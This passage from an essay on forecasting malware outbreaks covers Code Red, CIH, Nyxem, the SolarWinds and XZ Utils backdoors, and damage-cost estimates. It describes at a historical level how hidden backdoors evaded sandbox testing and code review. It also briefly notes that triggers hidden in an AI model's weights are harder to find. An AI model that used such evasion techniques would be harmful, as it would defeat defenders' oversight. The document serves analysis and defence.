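where λ is the infection rate along each link divided by the removal rate. With λ = 0.05 the result is about 0.25 percent. If every machine had exactly six links, the threshold would be about 1/6 and the same virus would die out. The formula gives very low prevalence over a wide range of λ, so nobody has to suppose that every virus sat a hair above the threshold.

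Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also analyzed reports of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Those that infected boot sectors or documents lasted about 14 months on average, although antivirus companies usually had a remedy within days or weeks. Their simulations produced similar lifetimes, but the match doesn't prove that people exchanged files over a network like the simulated one. The result also depends on how common very well-connected machines are. If they are rare enough, infections behave as they do in ordinary networks, according to a follow-up paper, *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*.

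Local sharing and highly connected machines both explain slow growth and low prevalence, so the virus counts do not show which mattered more. The difference matters to defenders because slightly better defenses would eliminate a virus just above an ordinary threshold, but would only make it rarer on a network without a threshold.

### What IBM's researchers expected in 1995

By September 1995, when White and colleagues dismissed the "prophets of doom", they had worked out why particular viruses rose and fell. Stoned could copy itself only to diskettes in drive A and had started out on 5.25-inch disks, so it declined as manufacturers switched that drive to the 3.5-inch size. Jerusalem was among the most common viruses in 1990, but IBM saw it only once in the first part of 1995. It declined because Windows 3 often would not start on a PC with a virus of Jerusalem's type in memory. Users had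 to remove the virus before they could work, even if they never learned what was wrong.

Boot-sector viruses, such as Form, did not disturb Windows, and by mid-1995 they made up nearly 90 percent of incidents. Antivirus programs could not have caused the change because they detected both types. The IBM group concluded that changes in the computing environment had mattered more than antivirus software. In 1994 they had used this reasoning to predict, correctly, that boot viruses would keep increasing.

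They then applied it to the internet. They expected people to exchange more programs online, which would help viruses that infect program files, and to use fewer diskettes, which would hurt boot viruses. They called earlier network outbreaks "episodic", meaning that they lasted only days, but added that "this need not always be the case". They also thought that defenders would eventually have to respond faster than humans can.

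But every route they described carried programs or copies of diskettes. They discussed newsgroups and shared file servers, and did not mention viruses in documents or e-mail attachments. The Concept virus, which appeared in the summer of 1995, was already spreading through Microsoft Word documents. It used macros, small programs that Word allows inside a document. Office workers exchanged documents far more often than programs, and most did not think a document could run code. Within about two years Concept was among the most common viruses in the world.

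Stanford University's *The Prevalence of Computer Viruses* gives figures from an annual survey by ICSA Labs, a security testing company. In the first two months of each year, the monthly number of infections per 1,000 PCs was:

| Year | Infections per 1,000 PCs per month |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 10 |
| 1997 | 21 |
| 1998 | 32 |
| 1999 | 80 |
| 2000 | 91 |

The survey's rate can't be compared directly with IBM's, because the survey counted infections and IBM counted incidents. Still, the survey's rate rose ninefold in four years, while IBM had reported a stable one. The rise wasn't exponential either, since the rate grew by 11 in each of three years and by 48 in the other. Stanford University attributes the jump to Happy99 and Melissa, two viruses that spread by e-mail in 1999. Melissa can't have contributed, because it appeared in late March and the 1999 figure covers January and February. Happy99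 could have, along with the many document viruses already in circulation.

By 2000, boot viruses and program-file viruses had almost vanished from the survey. The IBM group had been right that the environment determines which viruses succeed, but its forecasts were about two types that soon became unimportant.

### Viruses that mailed themselves

Concept still depended on someone choosing to send an infected document. Melissa automated that step by mailing the document to the first 50 entries in a user's Microsoft Outlook address book when the user opened it. Recipients therefore got the message from someone they knew. If only one in 25 opened the attachment, each infected PC would infect two more, perhaps within hours. A diskette virus might need weeks to do the same.

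In May 2000, ILOVEYOU mailed itself to everyone in each victim's address book and spread worldwide in a day. In an ICSA survey chart meant to reflect the size of outbreaks, it caused nearly 80 percent of all incidents that year.

*Email networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Newman, Forrest and Balthrop, 2002) examined the network formed by address books, using data from a large computer installation. Links in this network run in one direction, because a person can be in someone's address book without having that person in their own. A diskette virus reached only the people with whom a user swapped disks, whereas a mass-mailing virus could try every address at once, including distant ones. The local sharing that had slowed older viruses therefore offered much less protection.

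### The Morris worm and Code Red

Worms could spread without anyone opening anything, and one had already caused a large outbreak years earlier. Robert Morris released his 99-line worm at six in the evening on November 2, 1988. By half past midnight, a programmer at Harvard was warning others that there might be "a virus loose on the Internet". A contributor to *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, a discussion among network operators, recalled an estimate that Morris's worm had infected 10 percent of the machines then on the internet.

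White and colleagues knew about the Morris worm and cited accounts of it. But *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that the few worms that followed it over the next twelve years spread only to a limited extent. Someone who estimated the risk from those years alone would have put it very low. Meanwhile the internet had grown enormously, and a large share of its machines ran the same software from one company.

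Code Red attacked a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. The security company eEye disclosed the flaw on June 18, 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of the worm appeared on July 12 and spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Each copy used a random-number generator to choose addresses to attack, but all copies started the generator from the same value, so they worked through identical lists and kept reaching machines that earlier copies had already tried. On July 19 a new version appeared with a random starting value, the only change that affected its spread. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at up to 2,000 a minute.

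The speed follows from arithmetic. There are about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the kind Code Red attacked, so with 359,000 vulnerable machines, about one probe in 12,000 would find a victim. Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 probes per second from each infected machine, or a new victim about every 18 minutes. Starting from one machine, the worm would reach half of the vulnerable ones in about four hours. The real outbreak began at about 10:00 Greenwich time and was growing fastest at around 16:30, so it took less than twice as long as this estimate.

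Moore and colleagues found that growth was exponential for much of that time. Code Red picked its targets at random from the whole internet, which is almost exactly what Tippett had wrongly assumed people did with diskettes. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Moore and colleagues suspect that many of the victims were office PCs whose users did not know they were running a web server.

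### Waiting for the internet to collapse

Code Red stopped spreading after the 19th of each month and could start again on the 1st, so experts had time to issue warnings. On July 29, Microsoft, an FBI unit and six other organizations published a joint alert, CERT/CC's *Public Alert about the Code Red worm* (2001). It warned of "sporadic but widespread outages among all types of systems" and said a mutated version might be even more dangerous. The next day, Microsoft's *Government and Industry Groups Warn “Code Red” Internet Worm Ready for Serious* (2001) said the worm was about to begin "hyper-growth" that could make some sites disappear from the internet.

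Russ Cooper of TruSecure, the parent company of ICSA Labs, went further. He told reporters that Code Red could infect 500,000 to a million computers within three days and cause "a meltdown". Associated Press' *Computer Users Warned Over Code Red* (2001) reports that he expected people to be unable even to reach Microsoft's site to get the patch. David Perry of the antivirus company Trend Micro was calmer and said there was no need to stock up on beef jerky.

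Eight hours after the worm restarted, Donelan (2001), in *A watched pot never boils*, told other network operators that he had seen no impact, but sensibly added that exponential growth "starts out small". Other experts allowed far more time than the worm needed, as new infections peaked about 15 hours after the restart. Chris Rouland of Internet Security Systems told the Los Angeles Times, in *‘Code Red’ Unleashed on the Web*, that the maximum impact would come after 36 hours. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, wanted to wait seven days because the original worm had taken that long to start spreading quickly. But the original worm had spent those seven days with the random-number mistake, which someone had since corrected.

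Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of August 1. A contributor to the network operators' discussion had predicted 100,000 to 300,000 within a few hours. Making that forecast required little more than the July count and some idea of how many owners had installed the patch. A later survey by Moore and colleagues found that, just before the second wave, 32 percent of the July victims had been patched, which would leave 244,000 vulnerable.

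Cooper's range was two to four times too high, which is still a reasonable forecast of spread. Predicting a meltdown was the larger error. The July wave had infected more machines than the August one, and the internet had kept working. Experts disagreed about whether Code Red had slowed it at all, because a freight train fire in a Baltimore tunnel had melted an important cable on July 18, the day before the worm struck, and could also have slowed traffic. IT World Canada reported that Matrix.Net, which measures internet performance, saw normal delays on the day of the fire and an increase the next day.

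A rival company, Keynote, found no significant effect from the worm when it compared the speed of large sites early in July with their speed later in the month (Olavsrud, 2001, *Code Red Worm Squirms Quietly*). That comparison is weak evidence because the worm did not exist until July 12 and spread slowly for its first week. Even if Matrix.Net was right, the evidence from July pointed to another slowdown rather than a collapse.

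*Code Red II Worm Spreads Nationwide* (Associated Press, 2001) reported that on August 8 Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same flaw, cut off internet access for Associated Press employees for most of the day. The joint alert's warning of sporadic outages was therefore closer to the truth than Cooper's, although a different worm caused the outage.

Counting addresses can overstate the number of infected computers. Between August 2 and August 16, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses send out the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one infected PC could be counted many times.

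The next big worm, Slammer, struck in January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which a patch had existed for six months. The whole worm fitted into a single packet, and an infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes. It carried no destructive payload, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and airline bookings. White and colleagues had expected that defenders would have to act faster than humans can, and less than eight years later Slammer spread that fast.

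### Which assumption failed

Tippett's forecast failed because he assumed that any PC could infect any other and that early growth would continue. In the model's terms, his *b* was too high for diskettes and he kept it constant. Cooper's forecast used a roughly correct *b* and a passable estimate of how many machines were vulnerable, but he assumed that that many infected machines would overwhelm the network.

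The IBM group underestimated what was coming because their forecast covered only the routes they had already seen viruses use. Their estimate of spread by diskette was good, and more years of the same data would have improved it but revealed nothing about documents that mailed themselves. A careful forecaster in 1995 would have needed to estimate separately the chance that a new route would open within five years. The forecaster could not have calculated that chance from incident counts, but the spread of e-mail, the programs inside Word documents and the Morris worm were all reasons not to set it near zero.

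## Triggers: announced dates and secret conditions

Experts had almost two weeks to prepare for Code Red's return because anyone who took the worm apart could read the dates in its code. Michelangelo's trigger date, March 6, could be read the same way. Other programs wait for something outsiders can't look up, such as a password or a decision by the attacker. Forecasts should account for the kind of trigger because people who know the date can find and remove the virus beforehand, which leaves fewer carriers when it fires.

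### A virus that hardly anyone had

In March 1989 a Dutchman told a British researcher that he had found a new virus, Datacrime, all over his hard disk. From October 13 until the end of the year, running an infected program would make the hard disk unreadable and display the virus's name. Solomon recalls in *A Brief History of PC Viruses* that magazines repeated and embellished the first description until the trigger date became October 12. American newspapers called Datacrime the Columbus Day virus, and one story blamed Norwegian terrorists who thought Eric the Red deserved credit for discovering America.

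In the summer, Virus Bulletin wrote that nobody could easily tell how common the virus was, and that even crude statistics would have to wait until after the trigger date. CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer security team, tried to collect some before that date. Its *Information about Columbus Day (Datacrime) Virus Affecting IBM PCs and PC Compatibles* (1989), dated September 22, asked the department's sites to check PCs at random and report the numbers tested and infected. It also passed on an industry association's finding that infections were "minimal". Russell Brand, an adviser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, called the virus "very, very rare but very destructive" in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Firms Say Virus Threat Is Serious* (1989).

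People took precautions anyway. Dutch police stations sold a detection program for a dollar, then had to recall it because it raised false alarms. IBM sent its customers a scanner in September, and many large companies checked their PCs for the first time. According to Solomon, these companies found the usual viruses but hardly ever Datacrime.

The Los Angeles Times' *‘Friday the 13th’ Electronic Virus Fails to Cause Dreaded Havoc* (1989) reported only a handful of infections worldwide, and experts couldn't decide whether precautions had worked or the virus had always been rare. The newspaper described a Hughes Aircraft plant with about 4,000 PCs, where hundreds of users were given a detection program and the virus never appeared. It also described the University of California at Irvine, which had several thousand PCs, took what its manager called "a very laid-back approach" and had no reports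 of the virus either. If precautions had made the difference, Irvine should have done worse. Virus Bulletin (1990) also thought the virus was rare, because viruses usually needed at least a year to spread around the world and this one had had about seven months.

October 13 was a Friday, and reporters muddled the count of Datacrime cases by confusing it with the far more common Jerusalem virus, which deletes programs on every Friday the 13th. RTÉ (1989), the Irish broadcaster, reported that the Royal National Institute for the Blind in London had lost months of work. Solomon found four computers there with Jerusalem, which had deleted a few program files that were easy to replace. John McAfee, whose estimates would later feature in the Michelangelo scare, called Datacrime "a dud", and Solomon thinks it highly likely that no American user had it at all. That may go slightly too far, since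 Brand's group had examined an infected computer, but confirmed cases were very few.

### Ten months of warning about CIH

CIH did far more damage, and people had known about it for longer. Chen Ing-hau, a student in Taiwan, wrote it in 1998, and it infected programs for Windows 95 and 98. On its trigger date, it overwrote the first megabyte of every hard disk. This made the files inaccessible, though specialists could often recover them. On some PCs it also erased part of the BIOS, the startup program stored in a chip on the main circuit board. Those machines would not start until someone replaced the chip or the board.

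According to the encyclopedia entry *CIH (computer virus)*, antivirus researchers had a sample by June 1998, and all the major antivirus programs could detect the virus that summer. The press warned about it in July, but it did little damage in the United States on July 26. A representative of IBM's research center said that "the virus just died" because people don't share programs. On August 26, the virus struck about 750 American PCs. *Anti-CIH-pating the Future*, a Virus Bulletin editorial from that August, said that CIH "has had its fifteen minutes of fame".

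The quiet summer was weak evidence of what was coming. CIH had several versions. The one that struck in July and August triggered on the 26th of every month, while the most widespread version triggered only on April 26, which had not yet come. July 26 was also a Sunday, when many office PCs were off. A monthly trigger exposes infected machines every month, whereas the April version could spread for most of a year without giving its victims any reason to look for it.

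Warnings reached some of the countries that later suffered most. China's public security authorities warned about CIH in September 1998, according to a translator's note to Cao's *The Wolf Has Come* (1999), an article in the Chinese army's newspaper. The virus still hit many Chinese government computers. In South Korea, the antivirus company AhnLab recalls in *A Turning Point in Korea’s Cybersecurity Industry (1999)* (2025) that it told the press before the trigger date that people should prepare, but few listened.

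AhnLab's founder, Charles Ahn, had also written about the situation in South Korea for Virus Bulletin (1999), in an issue that went to press in late March. Citing his letter, *CIH (computer virus)* reports that the country's five largest online services had passed infected software to tens of thousands of customers. So a reader of a specialist journal in Britain could have known that the virus was common in South Korea about a month ahead.

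The American warnings came later and were louder. Bekker's *CIH May Return on Monday* (1999) reported alerts from antivirus companies on April 23. The CERT Coordination Center published its own that day after people asked it for information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Experts Warn Computer Users of New Data-Destroying Virus* (1999). But a *New York Times* columnist argued that antivirus companies exaggerated such threats to sell software, and The Register's *Hooray, hooray, it’s CIH virus day* (1999) predicted "a few sniffles".

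### How countries counted the damage

The numbers published over the following days came from ministries, newspapers and companies that repaired PCs, and they rarely measured the same thing.

| Country | Computers affected | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | About 300,000 | Officials, for offices, schools and businesses | CBS News |
| South Korea | Up to 15% of all computers | Unnamed industry officials | CBS News |
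| Turkey | 300,000 | Not given | CBS News |
| China | At least 7,600 | State media, counting damaged computers | CBS News |
| China | 100,000 | Estimate by the head of an antivirus company | CBS News |
| Bangladesh | At least 10,000 | Statement by the national computer society | CBS News |
| United States | 2,328 | Damage reports confirmed by CERT | *CIH (computer virus)* |
| United States | Fewer than 10,000 of 50 million | *New York Times* | *CIH (computer virus)* |

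Most of these figures come from CBS News' *Chernobyl Virus Infects Asia*, an Associated Press story published the day after the virus struck. South Korea's vice minister for information said the virus had damaged nearly 4 percent of the country's computers. If that was 300,000 machines, the country had about 7.5 million, and the industry's figure of 15 percent would mean 1.1 million were affected. A later count put the total at 240,000, spread over about 1,000 companies, 300 universities and 200 public bodies. That averages 160 computers per organization and leaves out homes. All these numbers are round, which suggests that officials estimated them.

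AhnLab's phone records are more concrete but cover less. The company took 2,500 calls in two days, compared with about 400 normally. If the official figure of 300,000 affected PCs is right, each of the 2,100 extra calls would represent about 140 PCs on average. One call from a large company could easily cover that many, and other firms also repaired PCs, so the calls neither confirm the official figure nor rule it out.

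The two Chinese figures differ thirteenfold but may both be right. State media later reported that more than 100,000 computers were affected and that 5 percent of those suffered serious damage. That is at least 5,000 computers, fairly close to the 7,600 in the first report. The larger figure probably includes PCs on which someone merely found the virus. If other countries also counted such PCs, their totals overstate the number of lost disks. In the United Arab Emirates, one newspaper reported hundreds of affected computers and another reported up to 10 percent of all users.

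Even so, the difference between countries is much too large to be a counting error. If the South Korean figure were ten times too high, the virus would still have struck 0.4 percent of the country's computers, at least 20 times the American rate.

*CIH (computer virus)* gives two main reasons why CIH did less damage in America and Europe than in Asia. The first is that people in Asia often bought pirated software, which carried the virus, and fewer of them used antivirus programs. Korean users also downloaded programs from online services, so the IBM representative's remark that people don't share programs described American offices but not them. The second reason is luck, because the Melissa virus had frightened American and European companies a month earlier, and many people who scanned their PCs for Melissa found CIH instead. The Independent reported that American home users had some trouble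 but that companies had little.

Judged by their preparations, South Korea and Turkey underestimated CIH, although the warnings were public and correct. "The warnings were there but nobody took any notice of them," a Turkish engineer said. In the United States, where the warnings were most prominent, the damage was minor. That June, Virus Bulletin published Eugene Kaspersky's verdict that CIH had been a real catastrophe, which was true in Seoul but did not match what most readers in New York would have seen.

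### Nyxem's web counter

The count of infected PCs is much better for Nyxem, also called Blackworm. It began spreading by email in mid-January 2006. On the third of every month, it overwrote Word documents, spreadsheets and other common files. The first such date was February 3, so owners had about two and a half weeks to remove it.

Each newly infected PC contacted a web page with a public visitor counter, presumably so that the worm's author could follow its progress. David Moore and Colleen Shannon, who had also measured Code Red, analyzed the counter's records. Because one PC could visit many times and a whole office could share one internet address, they had to estimate the number of infected computers, which they put at between 469,507 and 946,835 by February 1. The upper figure is about twice the lower, which is very good for a virus count. The records also contained addresses, so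 volunteers could tell internet providers which of their customers had the worm.

On February 3, antivirus companies heard of only scattered losses from Nyxem. Milan's city government had switched off about 10,000 PCs as a precaution. The damage count is much less reliable than the infection count, because many of the infected PCs were in India and Peru, where home users had little reason to report lost files to a foreign company. But about 10,000 cases of CIH had made national news in Bangladesh, so if Nyxem had wiped the files on several hundred thousand PCs, newspapers in the worst-hit countries would probably have reported it. Owners or providers must have cleaned or disconnected many machines in time, but nobody knows how many.

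### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a different kind of trigger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The lecture is about compilers, the programs that translate human-written source code into instructions a machine can run.

Thompson changed a compiler to recognize the source code of the Unix login program and, when translating it, add a second password that he knew. The login program's source showed nothing wrong, but anyone who read the compiler's source would find the trick. So Thompson added another rule, which made the compiler insert both rules whenever it translated a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code, and the compiler would still pass the backdoor on to each new version built from the clean source.

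A system with this backdoor works normally for everyone who does not type the password, and the backdoor has no trigger date that would expose it. Reading the source code does not help, because the rules are no longer there. Thompson credited the idea to an earlier US Air Force security review and presented his version as a demonstration, so it is not evidence of how often people do this. It does show that people can inspect a system thoroughly and still miss a backdoor because they looked in the wrong place.

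David Wheeler later developed a check for this kind of backdoor. An inspector compiles the compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the original compiler does not contain the backdoor, the second result should match it exactly. The check works only if the unrelated compiler does not contain the same backdoor, and someone has to think of running it.

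### SolarWinds and the 18,000 customers

Attackers did something similar to SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. They broke into the system that assembled Orion and installed a program that swapped in an altered source file during assembly, then put the original back, so developers who looked at the source code saw nothing unusual. From March 2020, SolarWinds distributed the altered updates under its own digital signature. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

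The hidden code first waited for up to two weeks. Security companies often test suspicious software by running it for a few minutes on an isolated computer, and a test that short would have found nothing. The code then checked its surroundings and stopped if it seemed to be in a laboratory or if certain security tools were running. Otherwise, it sent the attackers information that identified the victim's network, and they decided whether to go on. Because the last part of the trigger was a human decision, nobody could have predicted it from the code.

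SolarWinds told investors in December 2020 that about 33,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 had installed an affected update. The White House said in February 2021 that the operation had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, though some victims of the same attackers had no connection to SolarWinds. The company later estimated that the attackers had used the Orion backdoor to break into fewer than 100 customers.

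| Stage | Organizations | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Orion customers | 33,000 | |
| Installed an affected update | Up to 18,000 | Up to 55% |
| Attackers broke in through it | About 100 | About 0.6% |

A forecaster who counted every carrier as a victim would have been about 180 times too high. But multiplying 100 victims by the average loss at an ordinary Orion customer would have given too low an estimate of the harm, because the attackers chose valuable targets, including the Treasury and the Justice Department. When people choose where to trigger a backdoor, forecasters should estimate the loss at the organizations those people would choose.

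The backdoor went undiscovered for almost nine months. The security company FireEye found it in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. Its staff had noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account, which led them to the intruders and eventually to Orion. FireEye was unusually well equipped to notice an intrusion, and it detected the attackers' activity after the trigger had fired.

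### Half a second

No one is known to have used the backdoor in XZ Utils before it was discovered. XZ Utils is a free set of data compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work and gained the right to publish new versions. The February and March 2024 releases contained hidden code that affected the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

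Only someone with a particular secret key could activate the XZ backdoor and run commands on the affected server. The code could recognize the key but did not contain it, so the trigger was better hidden than a virus's activation date or a password that someone might extract from the program. A researcher who fully analyzed the backdoor still could not activate it with the original key or predict when the key's owner would.

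Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer and PostgreSQL developer, was measuring a database's speed on a test version of Linux when he noticed that logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd error messages from a few weeks before. He traced both problems to XZ Utils and published his findings on March 29, 2024, about five weeks after the first affected release. Linux distributors withdrew the affected releases at once. By then, the releases had reached mostly test and frequently updated versions of Linux, and few of the servers companies rely on.

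The delay occurred whether or not anyone used the key, so Freund could notice it. If the code had been more efficient, he would have had no reason to look. Being open source was not enough to protect the software. Many people could have read the same files, but only Freund happened to be timing logins that closely.

### When a known date helps

A public trigger date can be safer than a secret condition because it draws attention and people clean their machines. It helps when owners hear about the date, believe it and have a program that can find the virus. Datacrime and Michelangelo drew plenty of attention, as did Conficker's April 1 date in 2009. CIH's date was just as public, but it led to little cleaning in South Korea and Turkey. The scare over Melissa, which had nothing to do with CIH's date, prompted much of the cleaning in the United States.

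A trigger date also becomes public only after someone has found the virus and read its code. On March 20, 2013, a destructive program wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters at about two in the afternoon. The attackers had set the time in advance, but no one else had seen the code, so the date gave no more warning than a secret password would have. Early discovery therefore matters more for warning than whether the trigger is a date.

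| Case | From release to discovery | From discovery to trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Datacrime | Weeks | 7 months |
| CIH | About 2 months | 10 months |
| Nyxem | Days at most | About 2½ weeks |
| SolarWinds | Almost 9 months | None, because attackers had already used it |
| XZ Utils | 5 weeks | No known use |

Viruses tend to be discovered early because they copy themselves onto thousands of machines, and eventually someone sends a sample to an antivirus company. The SolarWinds and XZ Utils backdoors were carried by ordinary software updates and didn't need to copy themselves, so they could stay hidden in a way that a spreading virus can't.

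The evidence for the other half of the pattern is stronger. While the SolarWinds backdoor was secret, it attracted no attention and nobody removed it on purpose. But once someone exposes a secret trigger, people may respond faster than they do to a date, as the Linux distributors did, because they don't know how much time they have. Reading the code can then at least show which machines carry the backdoor, though this is harder when the trigger is in an AI model's weights.

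### Cases missing from the record

Known cases are a poor sample of secret triggers, because they include only the backdoors that someone found, and backdoors are easier to find when attackers use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers plant 100 secret backdoors and use ten. Defenders find half of the ten, because break-ins leave traces, but only 2 percent of the other 90. The record will then contain about seven backdoors, five of which attackers had used. Someone who relied on that record would conclude that attackers use about three in four of their backdoors, when they actually use one in ten, and would not know about the other 93.

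The number of undiscovered backdoors could also be close to zero. The known cases can't settle this, because SolarWinds and XZ Utils would look the same whether there were three backdoors in total or three hundred. Estimating the number would require searching a random sample of software with a method whose detection rate for planted backdoors is known. Freund's discovery can't substitute for such a search, because nobody knows how many programs with equally well-hidden backdoors he and others have used without noticing.

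The record of date triggers has a different gap, because people remember the dates that newspapers announced and those that did great damage, and forget nearly all the others. When CIH struck again on April 26, 2000, the South Korean ministry received about 2,000 complaints, according to Kaspersky Lab. That is far more than the confirmed cases of Datacrime worldwide, but Datacrime, a false alarm, is more famous. Of the roughly 25 viruses that one antivirus company listed for March 1992, only Michelangelo is still well known. If most of the others did nothing, leaving them out makes a typical trigger date look more dangerous than it was. If some did moderate damage that nobody added up, leaving them out makes it look as if every trigger date was either a false alarm or a disaster.

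## Putting a price on damage: invented totals and a few very large losses

Damage is hard to total even for well-known outbreaks. ILOVEYOU, the virus that mailed itself around the world in May 2000, usually appears on lists of the costliest viruses at $10 billion or more. Computer Economics, a California research firm, announced the $10 billion figure a day after the virus appeared, as a forecast for the coming week.

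### How ILOVEYOU came to cost $10 billion

Ruston (2000), in *Computer Virus Impact*, quotes Samir Bhavnani, one of the firm's analysts, explaining the calculation. About 45 million people had received the e-mail, about half of them had suffered a significant delay, and the median cost was $100 each. Those inputs give a much smaller total:

45 million × ½ × $100 = $2.25 billion

This roughly matches the firm's estimate for the first day. The rest was apparently a projection. *Social aspects of the Love Bug virus* (Martin, 2000) reports that Computer Economics expected the damage to grow by $1 billion to $1.5 billion a day until the virus was gone. Six more days at that rate would bring the total to $8 billion to $11 billion.

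The inputs were weak too. Nobody could count the recipients of an e-mail worldwide in a day. Bhavnani also needed the average cost rather than the median, and the average is higher when a few companies lose a great deal. The $100 figure was probably too high, though. Computer Economics' *Virus Attacks Cost Organizations $17.1 Billion in 2000* (2002) counts the costs of cleaning machines, restoring files and lost productivity during outages. *Love bug costs billions* (Masterson, 2000) attributes most of the damage from ILOVEYOU to lost staff time. At an assumed labor cost of $25 an hour, $100 is four hours of work. Counting all four as lost assumes that people did nothing useful without e-mail and never caught up. Some losses were more tangible, such as the about 4,500 photographs that a Norwegian picture agency could not recover, but those are harder to price.

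Martin found that the figures in the press came from only two companies. One was ICSA.net, where the chief scientist was Peter Tippett, whose forecast of exponential growth had failed a decade earlier. The table follows Martin's chronology and adds the North American figure from *Love Bug Computer Virus* (McAlary, 2000).

| Date in 2000 | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| May 4, 9 a.m. | ICSA.net | Over $100 million so far, up to $1 billion by Monday |
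| May 5 | Computer Economics | Up to $10 billion by May 10 |
| May 9 | Computer Economics | $5 billion so far |
| May 10 | Computer Economics | $6.7 billion so far |
| May 10 | ICSA.net | $950 million, North American businesses only |
| May 27 | Associated Press | Up to $10 billion, no source named |

By May 10 the firm's own count was a third below its forecast, but newspapers went back to quoting the forecast. The two companies' totals for that day cover different areas, and both can be right only if North American businesses suffered just a seventh or so of the world's damage. That is hard to believe when so many of the affected companies were American.

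A British firm, Mi2g, also published damage totals. Congressional Research Service's *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks* compares them with those of Computer Economics, in billions of dollars:

| Outbreak | Mi2g | Computer Economics |
|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Code Red | 2.62 | 2.75 |
| Slammer | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Klez | 14.89 | 0.75 |
| SoBig | 30.91 | 1.10 |

The exact match for ILOVEYOU is weak evidence that the figure is right. Two firms working separately would be unlikely to agree to the nearest $10 million, so one may have borrowed from the other. Their estimates for SoBig, a 2003 e-mail worm, differ 28-fold. Mi2g's totals could include damaged reputations and falling share prices, but both firms, which also sold security services, kept their models secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap those losses explain.

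Broader totals varied even more. InformationWeek's *Study Finds Computer Viruses and Hacking Take $1.6 Trillion Toll* estimated that viruses and hacking cost about 50,000 American firms $266 billion in 2000, or $5.3 million per firm, and scaled that up to $1.6 trillion worldwide. That total included hacking, but it was more than 90 times what Computer Economics estimated for all viruses that year.

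### One answer in a survey

Surveys that ask victims what they lost don't rely on secret models, but Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that such surveys deserve no trust either. An election poll works because every voter counts equally. With cybercrime, most people lose nothing and a few victims account for most of the losses. A sample of 1,000 people can represent the population well and still include only a handful of those victims.

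Suppose researchers survey 1,000 of a country's 200 million adults, and 20 people report a loss. To get a national total, the researchers multiply every reported dollar by 200,000.

| Who reported | Amount reported | Contribution to national total |
|---|---|---|
| 19 people, $500 each | $9,500 | $1.9 billion |
| 1 person | $50,000 | $10 billion |
| All 20 | $59,500 | $11.9 billion |

One person's answer accounts for 84 percent of the estimate. If that person really lost $5,000 and typed an extra zero, the total should have been $2.9 billion. If someone else lost $5,000 and reported nothing, that error would lower the estimate by only $1 billion. Because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit on exaggeration, Florêncio and Herley conclude that reporting errors push the total upward.

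In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft, the US Federal Trade Commission threw out two answers that would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of losses, roughly tripling it. Rare crimes are even harder to measure. If 1 percent of people are victims and another 1 percent make up their answers, half of the reported cases could be false.

Surveys of companies have the same weakness. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2003 survey by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute in which 530 organizations reported losses of $201.8 million. The two largest reported losses, $60 million and $35 million, made up 47 percent of the total.

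Surveys can also underestimate losses, because they can miss the largest victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that if losses were as unequal as American wealth, the top 0.01 percent of people would bear about 11 percent of the losses. A survey of 1,000 people would have a one in ten chance of reaching anyone in that group, and surveys that missed the group would tend to underestimate the total. Companies also have reasons to hide losses, such as avoiding lawsuits and falling share prices. In the 2003 survey, 75 percent of organizations had lost money, but only 47 percent could say how much.

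Later researchers tried to avoid a single total. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton, Böhme and colleagues (2012) separated direct losses, indirect losses and spending on defense. They estimated that one network of hijacked computers, which sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on blocking spam. A writer could truthfully cite either number as the cost of spam, though the second is several hundred times the first.

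Economists have also estimated damage from share prices, which don't depend on what victims choose to report. In one study cited by the Congressional Research Service, which covered 66 security breaches, the affected companies lost 2.1 percent of their market value relative to others. For an average company on the New York Stock Exchange, a 2 percent fall was about $88 million. These are investors' paper losses over a few days, and the studies do not show whether the prices recovered.

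### WannaCry and the alerts nobody checked

In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks did enormous damage through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw in Windows file sharing and built a tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Microsoft released a patch for supported versions of Windows in mid-March, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. WannaCry began on May 12, about two months after the patch, and NotPetya began on June 27, about three and a half months after the patch.

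WannaCry was a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected up to 10,000 computers an hour, according to the Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). A security researcher stopped most of the spread the same day by registering a web address that the worm checked before running. The analytics firm Cyence estimated the losses at $4 billion, a figure that has been widely repeated.

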